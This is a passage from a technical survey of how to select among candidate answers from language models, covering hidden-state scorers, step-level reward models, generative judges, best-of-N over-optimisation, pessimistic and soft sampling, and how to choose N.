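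*SCATR* takes the hidden state of a candidate's final token from the second-to-last layer and feeds it to a small network with two or three hidden layers and a few million parameters. The network learns from candidates labelled right or wrong, typically for a few hundred problems. Its cross-entropy loss weights right answers by the ratio of wrong to right, so that the rarer class still affects training. Each model that generates candidates needs its own scorer.

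The main experiments drew 16 candidates per prompt. The researchers always trained on one dataset and tested on another from the same field. For example, they trained on HumanEval and tested on KodCode, a set of 1,000 programming problems. The table gives eight of the 14 results. The confidence column uses whichever of four confidence scores did best in that setting. The step scorer is ReasonFlux, a process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters.

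| Model | Tested on | Best confidence score | Small network | Step scorer | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | HumanEval | 91.7 ± 0.9 | 93.2 ± 0.6 | 89.8 ± 2.5 | 93.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | KodCode | 83.8 ± 0.9 | 86.8 ± 0.7 | 82.5 ± 4.0 | 94.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | KodCode | 27.0 ± 0.2 | 33.1 ± 0.9 | 29.3 ± 1.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | KodCode | 61.3 ± 11.6 | 67.1 ± 12.2 | 64.5 ± 6.9 | 90.8 |
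| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME | 93.3 ± 0.0 | 89.8 ± 2.9 | 92.2 ± 1.9 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME | 52.2 ± 5.1 | 48.9 ± 3.1 | 41.1 ± 8.4 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | AIME | 33.3 ± 3.3 | 42.4 ± 5.5 | 37.8 ± 5.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | MATH-500 | 85.0 ± 1.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 | 88.9 ± 0.2 | 93.2 |

The network beat the best confidence score in 12 of the 14 settings, by up to 9.1 points in mathematics and 6.1 in code. Both losses were on AIME. The network beat the step scorer in 11 of the 14 settings.

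The results for code are more convincing than those for mathematics. The network did better in all eight code comparisons, although its largest gain, for OLMo on KodCode, closed only 15% of the gap between the best confidence score and the oracle. In mathematics, both large gains came from Qwen3-30B, and something seems to have gone wrong with that model's answers. On AIME it scored far below the 1.7-billion-parameter model of the same family, and even its oracle score was 11 points lower. This may be because many of its solutions ended before reaching an answer. If so, the network may have learned mainly to reject unfinished solutions, which should be easy to recognise from the final token. For the other two models, the network gained at most 0.4 points on MATH-500 and lost more than three on AIME.

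The ± figures are standard deviations over repeated runs with different samples of training data. For Qwen3-1.7B on KodCode, they are about 12 points for both the network and the confidence score. A confidence score needs no training, so its variation must come from the test candidates, which may have raised or lowered both selectors' results together. The gain of 5.8 points could therefore be quite stable or mostly noise, and we would need the run-by-run differences to tell.

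The researchers tried other layers, combinations of layers, and small transformers that read several hidden states, but none was consistently better. Fine-tuning the whole model to predict correctness gave similar accuracy but, in one case, took 206 minutes instead of under six. In mathematics, weighting a vote by the network's scores beat picking the highest-scoring candidate in all six settings.

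### A probe that knows the question better than the answer

Hidden states don't always help with selection. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a linear probe, which applies a logistic function to a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. They used the hidden state at the point where a reasoning model has finished thinking and is about to answer. They trained on 10,000 trivia questions, using Qwen3-14B and an 8-billion-parameter Ministral.

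On new trivia questions, the probe's probabilities differed from Qwen's actual accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 17.8 for the confidence Qwen stated in words. But when the probe was used to choose among answers, it did about as well as a majority vote and far worse than the oracle, whichever layer it read. This was true with up to 32 samples, on both models and all four sets of factual questions.

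Xi and colleagues explain the contrast using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Among answers to the same question, AUROC averaged 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral, while random scores would give 0.5. When answers to all questions were pooled, it was 0.07 to 0.24 higher, depending on the dataset. The probe had mostly learned which questions the model could answer, and training a verifier with cross-entropy does not prevent this.

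The network in *SCATR* used a similar loss and still improved selection for code, so the loss can't be the whole explanation. The type of task may matter more. A broken program can contain visible signs of an error, which can be detected in the model's hidden state. But if a model doesn't know what year a treaty was signed, its hidden state may not differ between a correct guess and a wrong one.

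### Preference pairs and the wrong kind of quality

For open-ended writing, where there is often no right answer to check, a reward model can learn from people's choices between two responses. The Bradley–Terry loss for one such pair is

L = −log σ(r(x, y_a) − r(x, y_b)),

where y_a is the preferred response. If the model scores y_a two points higher, the loss is 0.13, and if it scores y_a two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Only the difference between the two scores matters.

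Companies and research groups publish reward models trained on large collections of such pairs, and a developer can use one without labelling anything. However, the model may have learned a different kind of quality from the one the task needs. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* tested this on texts meant to suit a particular user, such as headlines in the style of one journalist. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 64 candidates per prompt, given some of the user's earlier writing or a summary of it. The task reward was ROUGE-L, which measured how much of each candidate's wording matched, in the same order, the text the user had actually written.

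Larger pools helped little when four general reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were used to choose among candidates. On short texts, scores for the best model's choices levelled off by 16 candidates. On long answers to questions, its choices never scored higher than a single sample. Scores kept rising only on explanations of product recommendations, and they rose slowly. At 64 candidates, the best general model for each dataset recovered at most 23% of the possible gain, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets.

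The researchers also trained a ranker with 2.8 million parameters on the generator's own candidates. It takes the hidden states for the query, the user's profile and the response, and learns to predict how far each candidate's ROUGE-L is above or below the average for that prompt, so recognising easy prompts doesn't help it. The ranker beat all four reward models on every dataset, and its selections kept improving as the number of candidates increased to 64.

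The small ranker won because it was trained on labelled pools, not because it was small. One of the 8-billion-parameter reward models had been a poor selector before fine-tuning, but when the researchers fine-tuned it on the same pools, it became the best selector on all nine datasets. Rankers with up to 30 million parameters achieved between 45% and 94% of that model's gain.

ROUGE-L is a crude measure of personal style, and chance matches inflate the oracle's score, as they can with image captions. The ranker also chose better candidates than the reward models when the choices were scored with BLEU. BLEU and ROUGE-L ranked the same candidate highest in only 12% to 37% of pools, so the ranker had not simply learned the quirks of ROUGE-L, its training measure. No people judged whether the chosen texts sounded like the user.

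### Scoring each step

A single label for a long solution doesn't show where it went wrong. A process reward model scores every step, and a program combines the step scores into one, for instance by taking the lowest. If z_t is 1 when step t is sound and p_t is the model's estimate, the loss is the cross-entropy added up over the steps:

L = −Σ_t [z_t log p_t + (1 − z_t) log(1 − p_t)].

The difficulty is getting the labels z_t. People can mark the steps, but this is slow and expensive. A cheaper method has a model continue the solution several times from each step and counts how many continuations reach the right final answer. A ten-step solution with eight continuations per step needs 80 more generations. These labels are also indirect, because a model may recover from a mistake or fail after a good step.

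Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, deliberately put errors into correct reasoning. They begin with a chain of logical deductions that a symbolic prover has checked. They change one step, confirm with the prover that the new conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and recompute the later steps as if it did. A language model then turns both the sound chain and the faulty one into ordinary prose. Because they chose which step to change, they know exactly where the first error is without anyone having to read the solutions.

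The trained scorer was used to choose among eight candidates on seven logic benchmarks. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 52.8% when the base model did the scoring, 57.5% with the best scorer trained on other step data, and 59.1% with the new scorer. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the corresponding scores were 56.7%, 61.0% and 61.5%, so the new scorer led the best alternative by only half a point. Training on 20,000 of these logic examples helped much less in mathematics. On a benchmark of finding errors in mathematical solutions, the Llama scorer's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100, rose from 4.1 to 19.2.

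Finding the first error in a chain is hard even for large models. Chi and Wang gave five of them 100 chains of seven to ten steps. GPT-5 classified 87% of the steps correctly but found the first error in only 58% of the chains. Gemini 3.1, the strongest of the five, classified 94% of the steps correctly and found the first error in 83% of the chains.

### Judges that write before they decide

A generative verifier is a language model that gives its verdict as text, usually after writing out an argument. It can compare two answers directly. The training loss is the ordinary one for predicting text: given the prompt and two answers, the model should produce the label l that people chose,

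L = −log p(l | x, y_a, y_b).

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained a generative model and a conventional reward model from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama on the same preference data. The generative model was significantly better at choosing between two responses on two benchmarks. Part of its advantage may come from the written reasons included with each preference. A generative model can learn from these reasons, but the Bradley–Terry loss uses only which response was preferred.

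To rank a whole pool, a selector has to turn verdicts into an order. *Generative Verifiers* (ICLR 2025) uses the probability of the verdict token as a score. Wang and colleagues point out that this probability is often uninformative when the model reasons first, because after a paragraph arguing for answer A, the next word is almost certain to be "A" whether the argument was strong or weak. They instead count how many comparisons each answer wins. Verdicts can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, and the selector then has to overrule the least certain of them.

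A judge that gives marks has a different problem, which is that candidates can tie. Ties also held back GPT-5 in Landesberg's tests. On a benchmark of terminal tasks for agents, an ordinary judge tied on 27% of comparisons. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces ties by averaging all the marks the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the judge would give one candidate 14, 15 or 16 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and another the same marks with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The most probable mark is 15 for both, but the averages are 15.1 and 14.8. The method still relies on token probabilities, but it uses those of the judge's mark instead of those of the answer.

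The judge scored the successful attempt higher than the failed one in 73.1% of pairs when it had one possible mark, and in 77.5% when it had up to 20. Averaging 16 repeated judgements raised the share from 74.7% to 77.4%. Averaging over three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with about 76% for the best single criterion. These gains are modest for so much extra judging, and the judge still gets more than one pair in five wrong.

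Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, got larger gains by judging separate aspects of each answer. Eight candidates compete in a knockout tournament. In each match, five judges compare the two candidates on one aspect each, such as the soundness of the logic or the use of units, and the majority picks the winner. Judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first, so each one sees the pair in both orders, and if its two verdicts conflict, its vote is chosen at random.

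The table shows the percentage of problems solved when GPT-5.2 wrote the candidates and the smaller GPT-5-mini judged them. HLE is a set of 300 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

| Selector, N = 8 | AIME | HMMT | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.0 | 26.9 | 12.0 |
| General 8B reward model | 68.0 | 30.1 | 11.7 |
| Tournament, "which is better?" asked five times | 69.3 | 31.2 | 11.0 |
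| Approval by aspect, one candidate at a time | 78.0 | 36.6 | 12.7 |
| Tournament by aspect | 82.7 | 39.8 | 15.0 |

The aspects improved results more than the comparisons did. On AIME, adding the aspects to the tournament gained 13 points, while adding the tournament to the aspects gained about five. When Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the candidates, a tournament with the plain question did worse than a vote on four of five benchmarks. The tournament by aspect had the best result in 14 of 15 combinations of generator and task. The exception was a chess task on which Gemini already scored 99%.

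A knockout is less reliable when only one candidate in the pool is right, because that candidate has to win three matches in a row. The majority of judges preferred the right answer in 78% to 92% of matches between a right and a wrong answer, depending on the model and task. If errors were independent, a lone right answer would win the knockout between 48% and 79% of the time.

Neither Kwok and colleagues nor Guan and Du train their judges, so a developer with too few labels for training can still try these methods, but would need a labelled test set to check them. The judges' criteria are also easy to change. When Guan and Du added a judge for conciseness and gave it three votes, the selected mathematics solutions became 8% to 16% shorter. Across all the weights they tried, the number of problems solved fell by at most three.

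### The price of a verdict

Scoring can take almost no computation, or more than generating the candidates. *SCATR* reports about 0.2 milliseconds for the network on hidden states, compared with 25 to 189 milliseconds for the step scorer. The network works only with open-weight models, since hosted services don't return hidden states. In the study of personalised text, scoring a pool with an 8-billion-parameter reward model took about as much computation as generating it.

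Comparing pairs takes more compute as the pool grows. Twenty candidates form 190 pairs. Kwok and colleagues first compare each candidate with two neighbours in a random ring, then compare all of them with the few that did best. With two leaders, this takes 57 comparisons. A knockout among eight candidates takes only seven matches, but if five judges see each match in both orders, it takes 70 model calls, each containing two full solutions. Guan and Du put the compute at up to about four times that of judging candidates one at a time.

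Montgomery and colleagues argue for verifiers that need little compute by timing how long it takes to write and score solutions on one graphics processor. Writing 32 solutions to an AIME problem took 1,434 seconds on average. Their verifier scored them in 1.7 seconds because it is small and reads only the final write-up, not the long reasoning before it. Heimdall, a generative verifier with 32 billion parameters, needed 3,424 seconds to judge all 32 solutions twice. In the time it takes to write eight solutions and judge them with Heimdall, one can write 32 and score them with the small verifier.

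Their best-known result is that the faster verifier, combined with votes, was up to 15.3 points more accurate than Heimdall on AIME 2025 in the same time. That comparison allows 13.8 minutes, in which, by their own timings, Heimdall can check only one solution and so has nothing to select from. At 15.7 minutes, enough for four solutions, the lead was 2.8 points. The faster method stayed ahead up to about 22.5 minutes per problem. Beyond that, more candidates add little, and Heimdall is more accurate because it judges solutions better. A developer with only a few minutes per problem should therefore use them to generate candidates, and consider a reasoning verifier once more candidates have stopped helping.

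### When every candidate is wrong

A scorer can't select a correct answer that isn't among the candidates. But a generative verifier can also write comments, such as that a program fails on an empty list or that a proof assumes what it is supposed to prove, and a model can use these comments in its next attempt.

In *LLM-as-an-Improver*, Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) built a selector that can add new candidates before making its final choice. A model judges each candidate against a list of requirements and records which ones it seems to meet, which it seems to break and which remain unclear. If every candidate scores below 0.5, or at least three judgements remain unclear, the model writes three more: a repair of each of the top two candidates and a solution that takes a different approach. New programs must compile and pass the public tests. The selector then chooses between those that pass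 and the original winner.

They tested it on the 1,055 programming problems of LiveCodeBench, with five candidates per problem. The same model wrote, judged and repaired the programs. For comparison, they used Kwok and colleagues' method to select from the original five.

| | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Pools with no right program | 117 | 215 |
| Of these, solved with new attempts | 18 | 7 |
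| Pools with a right program | 938 | 840 |
| Of these, final answer wrong | 18 | 8 |
| Accuracy, selection only | 87.6% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy with new attempts | 88.9% | 79.5% |
| Oracle on the original pools | 88.9% | 79.6% |

Selection alone was already close to the oracle, so only new candidates could raise accuracy much. They solved 15% of the Gemma pools and 3% of the Qwen pools that had no correct program. Mistakes on the other pools offset these gains almost exactly, so the final accuracy was about the same as the oracle's. Some of those mistakes would have happened anyway, since selection alone chose a wrong program in 14 Gemma pools and 11 Qwen pools that contained a correct one.

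Across eight benchmarks and both models, the method beat plain selection in nine of 16 cases, tied in four and lost in three. Most differences were about a point or less. The largest, four points for Qwen on GPQA Diamond, amounts to eight questions.

The comparison can't show how much the diagnosis contributed, because the rival method got no extra attempts. The new programs could also be up to 8,192 tokens long, twice the original limit. Three more ordinary samples at the longer limit might have solved some of the same problems, and it makes sense for a developer to try that first, since it needs no diagnosis.

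## Choosing N when the scorer is imperfect

Each extra candidate makes it more likely that the pool contains a right answer, but also that it contains a wrong answer with a high score. A trained scorer, like log-probability, is a proxy for quality, so enlarging the pool can stop helping or even make results worse. The best N therefore depends on the scorer's errors as well as the budget. This is easiest to work out for a check that only passes or fails each answer.

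### Wrong answers that pass

Suppose a program draws up to N answers and returns the first one that passes the check. A single sample is right with probability p, and the check passes right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. Among passing answers, the share that are right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

N doesn't appear in this formula, so drawing more samples makes a pass more likely but doesn't make a passing answer more likely to be right. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, 82% of passing answers are right if p is 0.2, but only 15% if p is 0.01. When p is 0.01, a hundred samples almost always include a pass, but about 85% of the answers the program returns are wrong.

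Reducing false passes helps much more than reducing false failures. Raising t from 0.9 to 1 lifts the 15% only to 17%, while cutting f from 0.05 to 0.005 lifts it to 65%. If f is zero, as it nearly is for a proof checker, there is no ceiling. Adding more judges doesn't necessarily lower f. Iyengar warns that when language models used as judges tend to miss the same error, adding more of them can make a wrong answer more likely to pass. For example, if each judge accepts a certain wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority of three accepts it 65% of the time, and a majority of nine accepts it 73% of the time.

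Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling for code. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem from each of several models, used the benchmark's original tests as the check, and graded the programs that passed with a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models had a larger share of passing programs that failed the hidden tests. For some models this share was so large that even unlimited attempts would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. A second benchmark of simple Python problems showed the same pattern. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests, so improving those tests would raise the ceiling. Using the same tests to select and grade the programs would have hidden the gap.

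### What a false pass costs

A wrong program that passes may do more harm than no program, because someone may deploy it. Stroebl and colleagues therefore assigned a benefit of 1 to each right answer, a penalty between 0 and 8 to each false pass, and a value of 0 to returning no answer.

A mix of easy and hard problems shows why this limits N. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.2 and half have p = 0.01, with the same check as before. If the first sample passes, it is right 68% of the time. If the first pass comes on the tenth attempt, that sample is right only 43% of the time, and on the twentieth only 22%, because most problems still without a pass by then are hard. If a false pass does as much harm as a right answer does good, the program should stop after seven attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the program should make only one attempt, and if it does four times as much, the program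 should make none.

In experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even when samples were free. It could be zero when the model was weak and errors were heavily penalized.

### When the scorer gives marks

Most trained scorers assign each answer a score, and the program returns the answer with the highest one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate exactly, in which a model has five possible answers to a prompt.

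| Probability of the answer | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The scorer ranks the three common answers correctly but overrates the two rare ones. These are the averages for the answer that best-of-N returns.

| N | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
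| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With up to eight candidates, selection mostly replaces worthless answers with good ones. Beyond eight, it increasingly picks answers that the scorer overrates. This over-optimisation eventually brings the reward below that of a random sample.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitted a curve to this rise and fall. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues used these labels to train smaller scorers with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with the small scorers and graded them with the large one. For best-of-N, the gain in true reward followed

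gain = d(α − βd), with d = √KL.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* fits the gain from best-of-N selection with the formula d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the scorer and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the returned answers from the model's ordinary answers. That divergence equals ln N − (N − 1)/N. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to about 147 candidates.

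| N | KL | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

The decline is slow because KL grows only with the logarithm of N. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using pools of up to 1,000, then found that it still fit pools of up to 60,000. Larger scorers and more training data gave higher true rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, scorers of every size were barely better than chance.

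As with log-probability, normally distributed noise alone can't explain the decline. Either the noise has heavier tails than a normal distribution, as Gao and colleagues point out, or the scorer systematically overrates some answers.

Their scorers were based on GPT-3, but newer ones can have the same problem. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained several scorers on the same data and used them to choose among answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Their own scorer estimates the chance of an error at each step, assuming the earlier steps are sound. It then multiplies together the chances of no error at each step. The figures are percentages of MATH500 problems solved.

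| Selector | N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome verifier | 51.6 | 51.8 | 49.2 |
| Ordinary step scorer | 54.2 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| Their conditional step scorer | 53.0 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| Oracle selection | 73.8 | 84.6 | 90.2 |

With 500 problems, a change of two points could be noise, so the outcome verifier may have levelled off rather than declined. But over the same range, the oracle gained more than 16 points, while the best scorer gained less than four.

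### Why a small divergence is not a guarantee

The formula for KL comes from ranks. Give each answer its percentile u under the scorer, as a number between 0 and 1. For a random answer, every value of u is equally likely. For the best of N, u has density N·u^(N−1), so

KL = ∫ N·u^(N−1) ln(N·u^(N−1)) du = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula assumes that no two candidates tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that in general it is an upper bound. If half of a model's samples are the same top-scoring answer, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 10 for N = 60,000.

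Selection can lower the average reward even when a small N keeps the divergence small. In Wahi's example, a second scorer is accurate or nearly so on four of the five answers, but gives 0.90 to the worthless answer that the model writes half the time. Choosing between two candidates with this scorer lowers the average reward from 0.31 to 0.18, with a divergence of at most 0.19.

A larger divergence can be less harmful than a smaller one. In another of Wahi's examples, a model has three equally likely answers and the scorer overrates the second. Changing the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 gives a divergence of 0.280 and makes the overrated answer less likely. Changing them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 gives a divergence of 0.013 but makes it more likely.

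If the scorer's errors all lie within a range of width M, the KL divergence limits the increase in its average overestimate to at most M√(KL/2). When rewards and scores both run from 0 to 1, M can be as large as 2. The limit for N = 4 is then 1.13, but no overestimate on that scale can exceed 1. The limit is useful only if the developer already knows that the scorer never makes large errors.

### A scorer that is accurate on average

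Developers usually know a scorer's average error on ordinary samples. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out what knowing this error guarantees. They fix one prompt, assume that the true reward lies between 0 and R_max, and write ε² for the scorer's mean squared error on ordinary samples. The selector can draw samples and see their scores and probabilities, but not their true rewards.

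The guarantee also depends on how rare good answers are. For an ideal distribution of answers π*, Huang and colleagues define the coverage coefficient as

C = the average of π*(y | x) / p(y | x) over answers y drawn from π*.

This differs from pass@N coverage. If a model is right with probability p, and the ideal is to return only its right answers in the same proportions as the model produces them, then C is 1/p. For a model that is right 5% of the time, C is 20.

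Regret here is the average reward of the ideal distribution minus that of the selector. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method, however many samples it draws, there are cases with a regret of at least

¼ √(C·ε²).

With C = 20 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.11. For best-of-N they prove an upper bound which, leaving out constant factors, is

R_max · C · ln(R_max/ε) / N + ε√N.

The first term falls as N grows because the pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term rises because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as common as it is in ordinary samples. The mean squared error on returned answers can therefore be as high as Nε², a typical error of ε√N. Suppose a scorer is perfect except that it gives the top score to a worthless answer that appears once in 10,000 samples. Its ε is 0.01. A test on a few hundred samples would probably miss the flaw, but best-of-10,000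 returns the worthless answer 63% of the time.

Huang and colleagues also show that in the worst cases, regret grows in proportion to √N, apart from logarithmic factors. Even the best choice of N guarantees only a regret proportional to ε^(2/3), where ε is the scorer's error, while the lower bound is proportional to ε. Making the error eight times smaller therefore improves the guarantee for best-of-N about fourfold, although an ideal method could improve eightfold. The underlying problem is that raising N to find better candidates also exposes the selector to rarer errors.

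Their alternative adds a caution parameter β to separate the two. It uses rejection sampling, which accepts each candidate with a calculated probability.

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, score − λ) equals β.
3. Draw another batch and accept each candidate with probability max(0, score − λ) / (R_max − λ). Return the first one accepted.
4. If the program accepts none, return one further sample.

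With scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, R_max = 1 and β = 0.2, the threshold λ is 0.33 and the acceptance probabilities are 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. A high score makes an answer more likely to be returned, but no answer can become more than (R_max − λ)/β times as common, here 3.3 times, however many candidates the program draws. With a suitable β, the regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. That β depends on C and ε, which developers rarely know, so it still needs tuning.

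Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K with Phi-3-Mini and four scorers. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy relative to a single sample, with errors of about one percentage point.

| Scorer | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic sampling |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Pessimistic sampling prevented the loss with the weakest scorer and made little difference with the two strongest. The comparison favours pessimistic sampling, because the table uses the best β for each scorer but keeps N at 8,192. With the weakest scorer, best-of-N improved accuracy at first and then reduced it as N grew, so a smaller N would have avoided the loss. Huang and colleagues' own theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal when answers are simply right or wrong, as they are here.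 *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on GSM8K, and describes a different pessimistic method whose accuracy keeps improving with N.

### Measuring wins instead of average reward

Sriraman and Block question the assumptions behind this result in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, a reply published in March 2026. They point out that doubling every score changes the mean squared error but not best-of-N's choices. For a chat reply, there may also be no true numerical reward, since people only say which of two replies they prefer.

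They propose measuring success by the win rate, the probability that the returned answer beats an ordinary sample from the same model, with ties counting as half a win. They measure the scorer's quality by how often it disagrees with the true preference between two ordinary samples. Block also worked on the earlier paper, so the reply is partly a revision of Block's own work.

Under these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, but too large an N still causes over-optimisation. Sriraman and Block propose a method that prevents this by penalising answers that selection would make much more common than they are under the original model. It is simpler than pessimistic sampling, which can do arbitrarily worse under the same measures. The two papers don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions and measure different things.

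Win rate suits tasks where people only compare answers, but it ignores how bad the losses are. If the returned answer beats an ordinary sample by 0.01 in 98% of comparisons and loses by 1 in the other 2%, its average reward is lower than the ordinary sample's. For medical advice or code that handles payments, average reward is the safer measure. When answers are only right or wrong, the two measures lead to the same choices.

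### Two scorers for the same robot

The N at which over-optimisation begins depends heavily on the scorer. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia et al., 2025) compared two scorers on movements proposed by OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. OpenVLA proposed up to 64 movements for each of 1,000 recorded situations, and the error of the selected movement was its distance from the human demonstrator's movement.

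With 64 samples, RoboMonkey's scorer reduced the error by 21% compared with greedy decoding, and its choices kept improving as the number of samples grew. V-GPS, an earlier scorer that estimates how much a movement will help complete the task, reduced the error by only 6%, and its choices got worse with more than 8 samples.

The test favours RoboMonkey because its scorer was trained on the same measure the test used, with 20 million pairs of movements labelled by which was closer to the demonstrator's. Results on complete tasks are better evidence. On a real arm with unfamiliar objects and instructions, RoboMonkey succeeded in 60% of 40 trials, compared with 35% for OpenVLA alone and 30% with V-GPS. V-GPS used 10 samples in these trials, so it was already beyond the point where more samples stopped helping.

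### Voting among the winners

With an imperfect scorer, best-of-N depends heavily on luck, since a single overrated candidate can decide the result. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan et al., 2025) reduces this dependence by running best-of-N many times on the same pool of candidates.

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Pick m of them at random, allowing repeats, and note the final answer of the highest-scoring one.
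3. Repeat the second step about 10,000 times, which needs no further model runs.
4. Return the final answer that won most often.

Suppose N is 16 and m is 4. The top-ranked candidate wins 23% of the rounds, the second 19%, the third 15% and the fifth 9%. If the top candidate is wrong but the second, third and fifth all give the right answer, that answer wins 43% of the rounds and the program returns it, whereas best-of-16 would have returned the top candidate's wrong answer.

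The value of m determines how much the scores matter. With m = 1, the method is a plain majority vote. With m = N, the top candidate appears in at least 63% of the rounds and wins all of those, so the method selects the same answer as best-of-N. Rakhsha and colleagues found that setting m to the square root of N works about as well as more elaborate choices.

Across three models, two scorers and five benchmarks, the method beat best-of-N in 25 of the 30 combinations. These are some of the results on MATH500 with 128 candidates, in per cent.

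| Model and scorer | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Vote weighted by score | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ArmoRM | 51.6 | 60.7 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, ArmoRM | 52.2 | 52.9 | 53.9 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRM | 64.0 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 70.0 |

Rakhsha and colleagues' method gains up to 11 points over best-of-N, but most of that can come from voting alone. On MATH500, the method gained between zero and 2.5 points over a weighted vote, which takes just as little compute. However, it was more reliable than the weighted vote. On a set of common-sense questions, the weighted vote with Qwen fell to 54.9%, while best-of-N and the method both scored above 77%. Like a plain vote, the method fails when a wrong answer wins most of the rounds.

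### Softer selection and earlier stopping

Voting doesn't work for long texts, but the program can still avoid always picking the top-scoring candidate. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that picks candidate i with probability proportional to e^(r_i/λ), where r_i is its score and λ is a temperature. The method approaches best-of-N as λ approaches zero, and a uniformly random choice as λ grows. With λ = 0.2, candidates with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have probabilities of 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%.

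As N grows, the results settle on a fixed distribution in which each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(r/λ) and rescaled, so adding candidates eventually does no further harm. In Wahi's five-answer example with the first scorer, a temperature of 0.05 gives a reward of 0.40 in a very large pool, where best-of-N falls to 0.10. The best temperature gives 0.67, about the same as best-of-8. Softening mainly protects against a pool that is too large, and it protects less than pessimistic sampling does. With scores between 0 and 1 and a temperature of 0.2, it can still multiply an overrated answer's probability relative to a low-scoring one by up to 148.

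Like N, the temperature has to be tuned on the true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) offers an algorithm, HedgeTune, to do this. The paper also covers cases in which the true reward always rises with selection strength, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers, so a developer can't assume there is a peak.

Stopping early is another way to keep N small. Jacobson and colleagues convert each score to a percentile, the probability that a fresh sample for the same prompt would score lower. If the best candidate so far is at percentile u, the expected gain from k more samples is

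(1 − u) − (1 − u^(k+1)) / (k + 1).

Eight more samples give an expected gain of 0.39 if u is 0.5, but only 0.03 if u is 0.9. If the gain must average at least 0.005 per sample to justify drawing them, the program should draw eight more in the first case and stop in the second. In practice u is uncertain, so Jacobson and colleagues predict it from the first batch using a regression fitted on other prompts.

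This rule saves computation, but it relies on higher scores meaning better answers. A simpler rule that stops at the first score above a fixed threshold is a pass/fail check, so false passes limit its accuracy in the same way. The threshold rule also draws the most samples for prompts on which few answers score well. These tend to be hard prompts, where a passing answer is least likely to be right.

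### Setting N on held-out prompts

The best N depends on scorer errors that the developer hasn't yet seen, so no formula gives it in advance. But the developer can find it with the labelled pools already used to measure the selection gap.

1. Check that the scorer's training didn't include these prompts and that the labels are independent of the scorer, such as a fuller set of tests or human ratings.
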